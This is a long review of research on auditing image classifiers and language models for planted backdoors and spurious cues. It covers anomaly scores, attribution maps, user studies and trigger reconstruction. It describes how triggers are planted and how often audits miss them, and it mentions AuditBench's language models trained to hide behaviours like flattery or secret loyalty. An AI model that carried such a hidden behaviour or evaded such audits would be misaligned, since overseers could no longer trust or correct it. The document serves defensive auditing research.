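An auditor who used only caricatures would have found every backdoored network but missed three quarters of the spurious-cue networks. If she had used only Integrated Gradients, she would have missed most of the backdoored networks, though she would have found all those with spurious cues. She does not know in advance which kind of fault to expect, so she cannot use these results to choose a method. She could run both, but that would increase the chance of a false alarm.

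The detection rates of zero depend on the choice of distance. When Denain and Steinhardt computed LPIPS with other networks, they flagged a few of the models with missing classes or blurred faces. The pictures were the same, so they did contain some trace of the anomaly.

The perfect result on backdoors is impressive, because a backdoored network is almost as accurate as a normal one on ordinary images. It is also somewhat surprising, since the 50 detection images came from ImageNet and were the same for every network, so they presumably contained no triggers. The caricatures must have reflected some other difference in how backdoored networks represent ordinary photographs.

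This difference could be a side effect of learning the trigger, or it could come from part of the training procedure unrelated to the backdoor. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by training more networks with the same procedure, but without the trigger images, and checking whether caricatures flag them too.

### Which images the methods singled out

For the localization task, Denain and Steinhardt gave each method 40 normal and 40 abnormal images per network. The abnormal images contain the trigger for backdoored networks and the overlaid number for spurious-cue networks. The AUROC of the anomaly scores is therefore computed over all 1,600 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image.

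Denain and Steinhardt treat an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 as no better than chance. Across all methods and networks, 54% of results fell in this range and 31% were above 0.7. The remaining 15% were slightly better than chance or below 0.4.

The band is somewhat narrow. For a useless method and two groups of m and n independent images, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

σ = √[(m + n + 1)/(12mn)]

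which is about 0.065 for two groups of 40. The usual 95% range is therefore 0.37 to 0.63, and about 12% of useless methods would land outside 0.4 to 0.6 by luck. With the wider range, the share of results that are indistinguishable from chance could only be larger than 54%.

Attribution methods did very well on backdoors. Denain and Steinhardt report an AUROC of at least 0.95 for these methods, although one value in their table is 0.94. The difference is about 16 of the 1,600 pairs and does not affect the conclusion. Caricatures had flagged every backdoored network as anomalous, but at most layers their scores did not separate images with the trigger from images without it.

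Integrated Gradients had a similar problem with the spurious cue. It flagged all the spurious-cue networks, but its AUROC was 0.42 for the network trained with the number on every image. Images with the number scored slightly lower than images without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. This network had the strongest cue, so one might have expected it to be the easiest case.

This network never saw a photograph without a number during training, which may explain the result. A plain photograph is as unfamiliar to it as an overlaid number is to the reference models, so its attribution maps might differ from theirs on both groups of images. An auditor would then see high scores for both groups and have no reason to pay attention to the number.

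### Why detection and localization come apart

A method can succeed at detection and fail at localization, or the reverse, because detection depends on the level of the scores and localization depends on how the scores differ between images with and without the trigger. Suppose a backdoored network scores about 1.5 on every image, with or without the trigger. An auditor can easily detect it by comparing it with normal networks, which score about 1, but the AUROC for localization will be 0.5. Now suppose the network instead scores 1 on ordinary images and 1.5 on images with the trigger. The AUROC will be close to 1, but an auditor who has only ordinary images will find nothing wrong.

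Caricatures on backdoored networks resemble the first case. The caricature formula weights everything a layer represents, and a trigger might be only a small part of that. Suppose an ordinary photograph activates 500 units of a layer to 1 each, and the trigger activates another 10 units to 2 each. The inner product of the layer's activations with themselves is then 500 + 40 = 540, of which the trigger contributes about 7%. The caricature would mostly exaggerate the photograph. These numbers are invented, and no one has shown that this explains the failure.

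Integrated Gradients on backdoored networks resembles the second case, and the earlier example of the damaged joint and the tag shows how this can happen. There the normal network computes f₁ = s (joint damage) and the faulty one f₂ = max(s, 0.9c), with c for the tag. With a blank baseline (s = 0, c = 0), Integrated Gradients gives these results:

| Radiograph | f₁: attribution to joint, tag | f₂: attribution to joint, tag |
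|---|---|---|
| Damaged joint, no tag (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Healthy joint, no tag (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Damaged joint, tag (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Healthy joint, tag (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0.9 |

The two networks get the same attributions on all untagged radiographs, so an engineer with only those would detect nothing. Their attributions differ on tagged radiographs of healthy joints, so if her folder contained some, the scores for those images would stand out. A high AUROC means only that the maps for these images are unusual, not that they highlight the pixels of the trigger.

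This makes the strong localization results harder for the arthritis engineer to use. They came from a set in which half the images contained the trigger. If her folder contains no tagged radiographs, there is nothing to localize. If 5 of its 1,000 radiographs are tagged, then even with an AUROC of 0.95, she would have to look through about 50 untagged ones to reach a typical tagged one.

### What the comparison requires

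Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy. They had a dozen normal networks to compare with, and for localization they supplied the abnormal images. A failure is therefore more informative than a success. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams developed tools to help people identify planted triggers. Its organizers similarly argue that finding planted faults is a basic sanity check, though they accept that many real bugs may not resemble backdoors.

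Suitable reference models are the hardest requirement to meet in practice. If an engineer could train twelve arthritis networks and be sure that none relied on the tag, she could deploy one of them and would not need to audit the suspect network. If she trained them on the same radiographs as the suspect network, they would probably learn to rely on the tag too. The suspect network would then score about 1, because it would differ from them about as much as they differ from each other.

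*VISTA* (2026) has the same limitation. It audits vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by comparing each model's answers with those of its peers. Across six models and 19 topics, it flagged 142 cases for closer inspection, including models that refused questions about some demographic groups more often than others. Its developers describe it as a way to find divergence specific to one model, and it is not meant to catch every skew that all the models share. A spurious cue in a widely used dataset is likely to be such a skew.

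An auditor who relies on the score alone would also flag a network that differs from the reference models for a harmless reason, such as a different training schedule.

Other kinds of audit benefit from reference models too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which several teams built detectors for backdoored networks. One family of detectors looked for statistical irregularities in a network's weights without running it on any input. These detectors worked best on small networks and when a set of reference models was available, and were much less effective on large, complex networks.

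Techniques that worked for images often failed for language. The programme also found that ordinary training can create vulnerabilities that resemble backdoors, so networks trained on ordinary data might not be a clean baseline, even if nobody has tampered with them.

Some researchers replace the reference models with reference inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests this on backdoored image classifiers, using a set of inputs verified as clean. New inputs count as anomalous if the network processes them differently from the trusted ones. The method therefore attempts localization without a second network. It works better on many inputs together than on each input as it arrives, probably because inputs with the same trigger set off the same internal process and so form a cluster.

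*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applies a related approach to language models deliberately given faulty rules of thumb. The approach does not assume that a rare input pattern triggers the behaviour, so it suits spurious cues, which can be common. But the arthritis engineer would need a set of radiographs that she knows are untagged. If she has never thought of the tag, some of her trusted radiographs may have it, and other tagged ones will then look normal.

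### A distance in place of a viewer

Denain and Steinhardt used LPIPS to measure whether visualizations differ. A person looking at the same images might do better, for instance by recognizing a digit, or worse, by missing a difference that LPIPS detects. The results therefore do not show what a human auditor would have concluded.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a reliable test of attribution methods. The test should leave the network unchanged, keep the inputs similar to those the network was trained on, provide a correct answer to check against, and use a measure that responds when the attribution changes. Planted faults are a good source of correct answers. A distance such as LPIPS might not meet the last condition, because it can change very little in response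 to a small difference that matters.

Adebayo and colleagues, who did the bird-and-dog research, also ran a study with 54 participants. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images of dogs, the network's predictions and attribution maps from three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings for a normal network, one that relied on the background, and one trained on mislabelled images.

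| Attribution method | Normal | Spurious background | Mislabelled training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same for the network that relied on the background as for the normal one. With the other two methods, participants rated the background-reliant network lower, and most noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the network trained on mislabelled images more firmly, overwhelmingly because of its wrong predictions, which they could see without any map. The maps did emphasize the background, so the main difficulty in this study was using them to decide whether to recommend the network.

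### Visualizations of single units

All five methods in Denain and Steinhardt's study, including caricatures, need an input image. The study therefore does not test activation maximization for single units, which needs none and so might reveal a tag that is missing from the engineer's radiographs.

Caricatures have a practical advantage for this kind of comparison because they do not depend on which neuron represents what. If an auditor instead visualizes neuron 17 in two networks, the pictures may differ simply because neuron 17 represents something different in each. Olah (colah on GitHub) explained this in *Research*, an open GitHub note on unpublished work.

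The definition of a caricature shows why. Suppose a second network represents everything that the first one does, but with its activations rotated, so that f′(x) = Qf(x) for some rotation Q. Rotations preserve inner products:

⟨Qf(x′), Qf(x)⟩ = ⟨f(x′), f(x)⟩

The same image x′ therefore maximizes both sides, so the two networks have the same caricature even if their individual neurons have nothing in common.

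Unlike other units, a class output such as "goldfish" means the same thing in every ImageNet classifier. A researcher could therefore optimize an image for each class in each of the 12 normal and 24 anomalous networks and compute anomaly scores as before. For the spurious-cue networks, an overlaid number might appear in the optimized image. Denain and Steinhardt did not try this, but they released the weights of all 36 networks, so others could.

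### Planted faults in language models

No one appears to have directly replicated the study. The closest recent work, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), applies counterauditing to language models and also requires the auditor to identify the planted fault. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit to it.

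The auditor is a language model agent that can question the suspect model and use one additional tool. After investigating, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools to measure how much each tool contributes.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another model to generate many varied prompts for the suspect model, and the most successful tool raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that inspect the model's internals did less well. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into interpretable features, provided little benefit. A tool that altered the activations to make the model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

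How the researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected how often it was detected. They trained some models on documents that describe the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrate it. For models trained on documents, with the milder of two kinds of training against confession, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs, and tools that use the model's internals raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference. Detection rates for image classifiers might also depend on the planting method, so caricatures may not flag every backdoor, even though they flagged all of Denain and Steinhardt's.

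Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools revealed accurate evidence about the hidden behaviour when tested alone, but did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent made little use of the tool, sometimes it could not separate the relevant output from noise, and sometimes it had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. The arthritis engineer would face the same difficulty with a high anomaly score, since she would still have to work out that a hospital tag caused it.

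## Finding a spurious cue that the auditor does not know about

An engineer who suspects the hospital tag only has to confirm that the network uses it, while one who has never thought of the tag has to notice it first, possibly while looking at explanations of images that do not contain it. Adebayo and colleagues, whose paper introduced the arthritis example, designed an experiment to compare these situations. Earlier demonstrations that explanations reveal spurious cues had often involved cues that the researchers already knew or suspected.

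The experiment tests feature attribution, concept activation (which measures how sensitive a class output is to a user-chosen concept) and training-point ranking (which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction), but not feature visualization. It is still relevant because people who look at optimized images also have to recognize a cue they may not expect.

### Networks that rely on a tag, stripes or blur

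Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort hand radiographs into five age groups, grade knee arthritis on a five-point scale and distinguish ten dog breeds. They planted a spurious cue in the training images of one class, such as the pre-puberty group for hands. The cue was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. They describe the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible, because a viewer could easily overlook it.

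A network might ignore the cue even if it predicts the label, so they measured reliance with a spurious score:

SC = P[ f(x + cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

Here f(x) is the class the network predicts for an image x without the cue, and j is the class that had the cue in training. Suppose a network classifies none of 1,000 untagged radiographs as pre-puberty. If adding the tag changes its prediction to pre-puberty for 900 of them, its score is 0.9.

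Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious, and networks with scores below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal. A network with a score of 0.4 would belong to neither group, so the experiment covers only very strong reliance on a cue.

An engineer needs explanations of the model mainly when she does not suspect the tag. If she does suspect it, she can compute the spurious score without them by pasting the tag onto some radiographs and counting how many predictions change.

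### Attribution maps with and without the cue

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

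Their measure of known-cue detection compares a spurious network's map for an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value means the method correctly highlights the cue.

The cause-for-concern measure is the similarity between a spurious network's map and a normal network's map for an image without the cue. An engineer with no tagged radiographs has only such images. If the value is high, the spurious network's map looks like the normal one and gives her no reason to be suspicious.

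The false alarm measure makes the same comparison for an image with the cue. A high value means that a normal network's map looks like a spurious network's, so the auditor might reject the normal network. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

The table gives the range of average values across the three tasks.

| Measure | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Tag: Guided Backprop | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Blur: Guided Backprop |
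|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | not reported | not reported |

When the tag was in the image, the maps highlighted it fairly well. They did not highlight the blur well, so even an engineer who suspected the blur would have had trouble confirming this from the maps.

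Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but their numbers only partly support this. For three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern values for the tag are between 0.32 and 0.42, which mostly count as weak similarity on their own scale. The maps from spurious and normal networks therefore looked different, even on images without the tag.

However, Adebayo and colleagues do not report how similar the maps of two normal networks are, which is the baseline that Denain and Steinhardt use in their anomaly score. Adebayo and colleagues could have measured this similarity, because they trained five networks for each condition. Without this baseline, the engineer cannot tell whether a value of about 0.37 is unusually low.

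### Highlighting a cue that the network ignores

The false alarm results are a problem even for an engineer who has tagged radiographs. On dog photographs with a tag, the gradient maps of normal networks had a similarity score of 0.76 to the ideal map, compared with 0.71 for spurious networks. So the networks that ignored the tag appeared to rely on it at least as much as those that used it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied this problem more directly with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal, and a third set had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was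 equally common on cats and dogs.

They then added the watermark to test images and measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to that area, relative to the whole image. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps also resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, because the tag's sharp edges alone may make it stand out.

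Such maps could be worse than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 1,150 participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. As a control, some participants saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, which contained no information about the classifier. These participants predicted its decisions less accurately than those who saw no explanation.

### Concepts and training images

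Adebayo and colleagues used a concept activation method called TCAV. The user collects images that contain a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer from those of other images. The classifier's weights form a vector v that points towards the concept. The sensitivity of the output f_k for class k is then

S = ∇f_k(h) · v

where h is the layer's list of activations. S is positive if moving the activations slightly towards the concept raises the output for class k.

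For hand radiographs, the ordinary concepts were parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine. When Adebayo and colleagues also tested the planted cue as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than attribution. A statistical test on the ordinary concepts alone found no significant difference between the concept scores of spurious and normal networks. An engineer who tested only finger joints and wrist bones would therefore have had no clear sign of a problem, although this result does not prove that the scores were the same.

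The training-point ranking method estimates how the loss on a test image x_t would change if a training image x_i had more weight:

I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here ℓ is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Because this estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a linear model that imitated each network.

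If the engineer tests a tagged radiograph and sees that the most influential training images are also tagged, she may recognize the problem. But with a spurious network, more of these images also belong to the same class as the test image, which normally suggests that a network has learned something sensible, so she might become more confident in a faulty network. To avoid this mistake, she has to choose a tagged image and notice the tag.

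The ACE method is meant to spare the auditor from having to choose a concept. It divides images into segments and tests each as a possible concept. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation failed to isolate the tag in 75% of the examples they tried, and that it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Ratings from 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. They randomly assigned participants to a group that was told about potential spurious cues or a blinded group that was not. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or training-point ranking, or only the network's predictions in a control condition. They rated how likely they were to recommend a network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave reasons for their decision. The table gives the median ratings.

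| Explanation | Normal network, blinded | Spurious network, blinded | Normal network, told about cues | Spurious network, told about cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led blinded participants to reject the spurious networks. Among participants who knew about potential cues, only those given TCAV rejected them, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective in practice when the cue is unknown, and that TCAV is effective when the cue is known and visible.

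The explanations had some effect on blinded participants. The median rating for spurious networks was 3 with each of the three methods and 4 in the control condition, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. With training-point ranking, the median for normal networks was also 3, so those participants may simply have become more cautious. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median for normal networks stayed at 4. These two methods may therefore have given participants a weak signal, but not enough to make them reject the spurious network.

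Telling participants about cues did not clearly help TCAV separate the two kinds of network. The median ratings for the two kinds differed by one point in both groups, and the warning lowered both medians by one point. The rating of 2 might therefore partly reflect greater suspicion, although a median on a five-point scale could hide a larger change.

The participants also differed from the engineer. Only 51 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Specialists might notice more, but their knowledge would not necessarily help them think of the tag.

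Willingness to deploy a network is also an imperfect measure of whether someone has noticed a cue. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants considered a network fit to deploy even when they knew it was biased. Sixt and colleagues therefore asked people to rate each attribute of an image as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The images showed abstract animals made of blocks, whose colour and shape the researchers had correlated with the class.

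In the main study of 240 participants, a simple grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output helped people more than concept explanations did. Counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change to alter the output, performed about as well as the grid overall and helped with some attributes. However, participants judged only attributes that the researchers had named, while the arthritis engineer has no list that includes "hospital tag".

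### A classifier that reads the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain evidence of a spurious cue even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal network.

If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

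loss = 1 − D_JS

where D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious networks and those of normal ones. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution, in which case the classifier can only guess, and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers rarely came close enough to the optimum for this formula to be useful, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy as their score. Guessing gives 50%.

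They planted a small square, a vertical stripe or random noise in one class of two synthetic datasets of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each, using new images. The attribution maps came from Integrated Gradients. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three cues, for all images and for the hardest group, which were images without the cue from classes that never had it in training.

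| Dataset and explanation | All images | No cue, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites: attribution maps | 72–83% | 59–69% |
| dSprites: influential training images | 80–89% | 71–86% |
| dSprites: extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% |
| 3dshapes: attribution maps | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 3dshapes: influential training images | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| 3dshapes: extracted concepts | 57–72% | 56–64% |

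All accuracies are above 50%, even in the hardest group. The 3dshapes result is particularly surprising because the classifier was almost always right about maps in which Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a cue.

These results also show that SSIM can be misleading. For 3dshapes networks with the square, the cause-for-concern value was 0.83, which Adebayo and colleagues would consider high similarity, yet the classifier identified every spurious network correctly. The maps therefore differed in some consistent way that had little effect on SSIM. In another test, Cardozo and colleagues compared random maps with ideal ones that mark the planted stripe. The cause-for-concern value was above 0.99 for both, although only the ideal maps contain useful information.

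This can be reconciled with Clark and colleagues' finding that training had little effect on a watermark's importance in the maps. They measured the average importance of one area, whereas a classifier can use any pattern in the whole map.

### Who knows the cue

The cue that Cardozo and colleagues call unknown is unknown only to a human viewer, because their classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the same cue as the test networks. To build such a classifier for the tag, the arthritis engineer would have to train dozens of networks that rely on the tag, so she would already have to have thought of it. If she had, she could measure the spurious score directly.

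A better test of discovery would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on networks that rely on noise. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue, so their accuracies do not show whether a classifier would recognize a new cue. If reliance on any spurious cue leaves a similar trace in the explanations, a classifier could detect faulty networks without anyone knowing the cue, but it still would not identify the cue.

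The accuracy on unrelated images is consistent with this possibility. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious correlation can change how a network processes classes unrelated to the cue. But the spurious and normal networks also had different training images, so the classifier may have detected a side effect of that difference that is specific to one cue and one dataset.

The accuracies are also difficult to apply to an audit because half of the networks in the test were spurious. If one network in 20 is spurious and the classifier classifies 80% of each kind correctly, only about one in six of the networks it flags will be spurious.

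However, the classifier judged each explanation separately, while an engineer can examine many from the same network. If the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 explanations would raise its accuracy from 59% to about 97%. The errors are probably not independent, because explanations from the same network might share the same misleading features.

### What people notice

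The classifier's success shows only that the information is present in the explanations. A later experiment suggests that people may not object to a spurious cue even when it is easy to see. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) told 59 participants that an AI had classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. (They had simulated the AI.) To explain each decision, they showed five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way.

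Five photographs with the same background as the original implied that the AI used the background in its decision, while varied backgrounds implied that it ignored them. Participants had learned from an instruction video that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI can cope with new images, but they were not told that the background would be the problem. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

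Participants gave an average rating of 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, not a statistically significant difference. For 40 participants (68%), the two averages differed by less than 5 points. Another 14 preferred the same background, and only 5 preferred varied ones. When the person's distance from the tracks varied, which suggested that the AI was ignoring the most relevant feature, participants rated it higher if the background stayed the same. They therefore tended to favor an AI that appeared to rely on an irrelevant feature instead of a relevant one.

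These ratings do not establish that participants failed to notice the background. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged whether a feature matters for danger, rather than whether the AI should have used it. If so, they may have noticed the background but dismissed it as irrelevant. The arthritis engineer might likewise see a tag in every top-ranked radiograph and disregard it because tags have nothing to do with arthritis. Railway experts or AI experts might have responded differently.

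Some studies help participants more by telling them to look for shortcuts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants are told that a network can learn to recognize wolves by the snow in the background, and are asked to mark concepts that seem irrelevant to the task. They know what kind of fault to look for but not which concepts are spurious. An engineer could also look for shortcuts in feature visualizations, but she would find the tag only if it were visible in them.

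### Checking images and proposing cues automatically

Some researchers try to avoid relying on what a person notices. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of activation maximization that searches for a text prompt instead of pixels. An image generator turns the prompt into pictures that strongly activate a class output or an internal feature. For the class "padlock", the pictures showed a wooden pattern but no padlock.

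The method generates ten pictures for each feature and uses a segmentation network to measure how much of each picture the object occupies. If the average share is below a threshold, the feature counts as spurious. Nobody has to know the cue in advance, but the method can miss a cue that appears alongside the object. If the pictures for "arthritis" showed a large knee with a small tag, the knee would occupy most of the image and the feature would not count as spurious. Participants in the user study judged what the pictures showed for classes with and without known spurious features, so the study was not a blinded test of whether people discover a cue.

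*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) looks for the attributes a vision model relies on by running experiments instead of reading explanations. A language model agent proposes an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and observes how the vision model's scores change. Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes descriptions of new images with and without the attribute. If the vision model's scores for these images do not differ as predicted, the agent revises its hypothesis. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

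Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 types of planted attribute, and its conclusions became more accurate with more rounds. These models are easier to analyse than a trained network with a hidden shortcut, because each combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers the score when the attribute is missing. The cue therefore has no effect unless the object is present, and the agent starts with that object identified.

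The agent does not need an existing image with the cue if it can generate one. But it can only test attributes that it proposes, and it gets some of its ideas from the highest-scoring images in a fixed dataset. For the arthritis network, it would have to propose a hospital tag from general knowledge or find one in those images, and the image generator would have to add a realistic tag to a radiograph.

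## Reconstructing planted triggers without example images

Activation maximization seems suited to discovering spurious cues because it needs neither a tagged radiograph nor a guess that tags matter. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier and used nine methods to generate pictures of what might cause the abnormal outputs, without giving the methods images chosen for containing a trigger. They then checked whether people could recognize the triggers from the generated pictures.

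### Twelve triggers in one network

One of the triggers was a fork. Casper and colleagues used an object detector to find training photographs with forks in them and changed their labels to "cicada" without altering the images. They relabelled about one in every 1,500 training images this way, then trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes over the data. Afterwards, the network classified 30.8% of new photographs containing forks as cicadas.

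| Kind of trigger | What sets off the output | Triggers | Success rate on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in the style of another picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object | An object that was already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

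For each patch or style trigger, they altered one in 3,000 images. They pasted the patches at random positions, varied their colours and blurred their edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to any sharp edge.

Half of the patch and style triggers work in any image, and the rest work only in images of one class. For example, the green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but it should not change how the network classifies other objects. To teach the network this restriction, Casper and colleagues also added the star to images of other classes without changing their labels. The star resembles the earlier example of a tag that changes the diagnosis only on images from a portable scanner.

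### Visualizing the output unit and the neurons behind it

Four of the nine methods are forms of feature visualization. The simplest one maximizes the logit for "cicada" and hopes that a fork appears. Casper and colleagues did this with two parameterizations. One was the Fourier parameterization, in which the search adjusts the waves that add up to the picture. The other was a pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network g that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour:

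colour(u, v) = g_θ(u, v)

The search adjusts the weights θ of this small network. Every weight affects the whole picture, so the result tends to have smooth areas and connected shapes instead of fine noise.

They also visualized ten neurons in the layer just before the output, again with both parameterizations. To choose the neurons, they ran validation images through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time, and kept the ten that raised the cicada logit most on average.

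### Searching for a patch that changes the output

The other five methods look for something that makes the network see a cicada in a photograph of something else. The basic version is an adversarial patch p, which solves

p* = argmin over p of { average over x and t of [−log P(cicada | x with t(p) inserted)] + λR(p) }

Here x is an ordinary photograph, t is a random transformation and position, P is the network's probability and R is total variation. The search averages over many photographs and positions, so it finds a patch that works almost anywhere.

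TABOR, a method for finding backdoors, searches for a mask m as well as a pattern p. It changes each photograph to

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the photograph where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. Penalties on the size of the pattern favour small triggers. TABOR's developers had recovered triggers of a few pixels with it but had difficulty with larger ones.

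Two methods, called robust feature-level adversaries, use an image generator to search for the patch. The first adjusts the generator's internal activations to make one patch at a time. The second retrains the generator to produce many different patches that change the classifier's output to "cicada".

SNAFUE replaces synthetic patches with natural images. It first makes ten synthetic patches and records the activations they cause in the network's second-to-last layer. It compares these with the activations for 265,457 small natural images and keeps the 300 most similar, leaving out any image for which "cicada" is already among the network's top ten classes. It then pastes the 300 into photographs and selects the ten that raise the probability of "cicada" most. A person can describe a photograph of a fork more easily than a synthetic pattern, but SNAFUE can find a fork only if its collection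 includes one.

### What 1,000 participants recognized

Casper and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten equal groups. Nine groups each saw pictures from a single method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants looked at ten pictures and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

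The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind, with the fork listed separately as an example.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output unit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Output unit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% | 83% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% | 39% |
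| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% | 1% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| Feature-level adversary, one patch at a time | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% | 98% |
| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% | 1% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% | 71% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% | 88% |

No single method reached 50%. The combination of all nine scored 49%, which was not significantly better than the best single method.

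Recognition varied widely between triggers. With the CPPN picture of the output unit, more than two thirds of participants recognized each of five triggers out of 12, including 97% for the smiley emoji. But only 4% recognized the donut and 1% the strawberry. The high recognition rates are good evidence that feature visualization can sometimes reveal a trigger without being given an example of it. But a trigger can be unrecognizable in the picture even when it dominates the network's behaviour, as the strawberry did in 92% of the images it was meant to affect.

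For every patch and natural object, at least one method led 69% or more of participants to the right answer. If an auditor could choose the best method for each of these eight triggers, an average of 89% of participants would answer correctly. In practice she could not, because the best method differed from trigger to trigger and the pictures don't indicate which of them are reliable.

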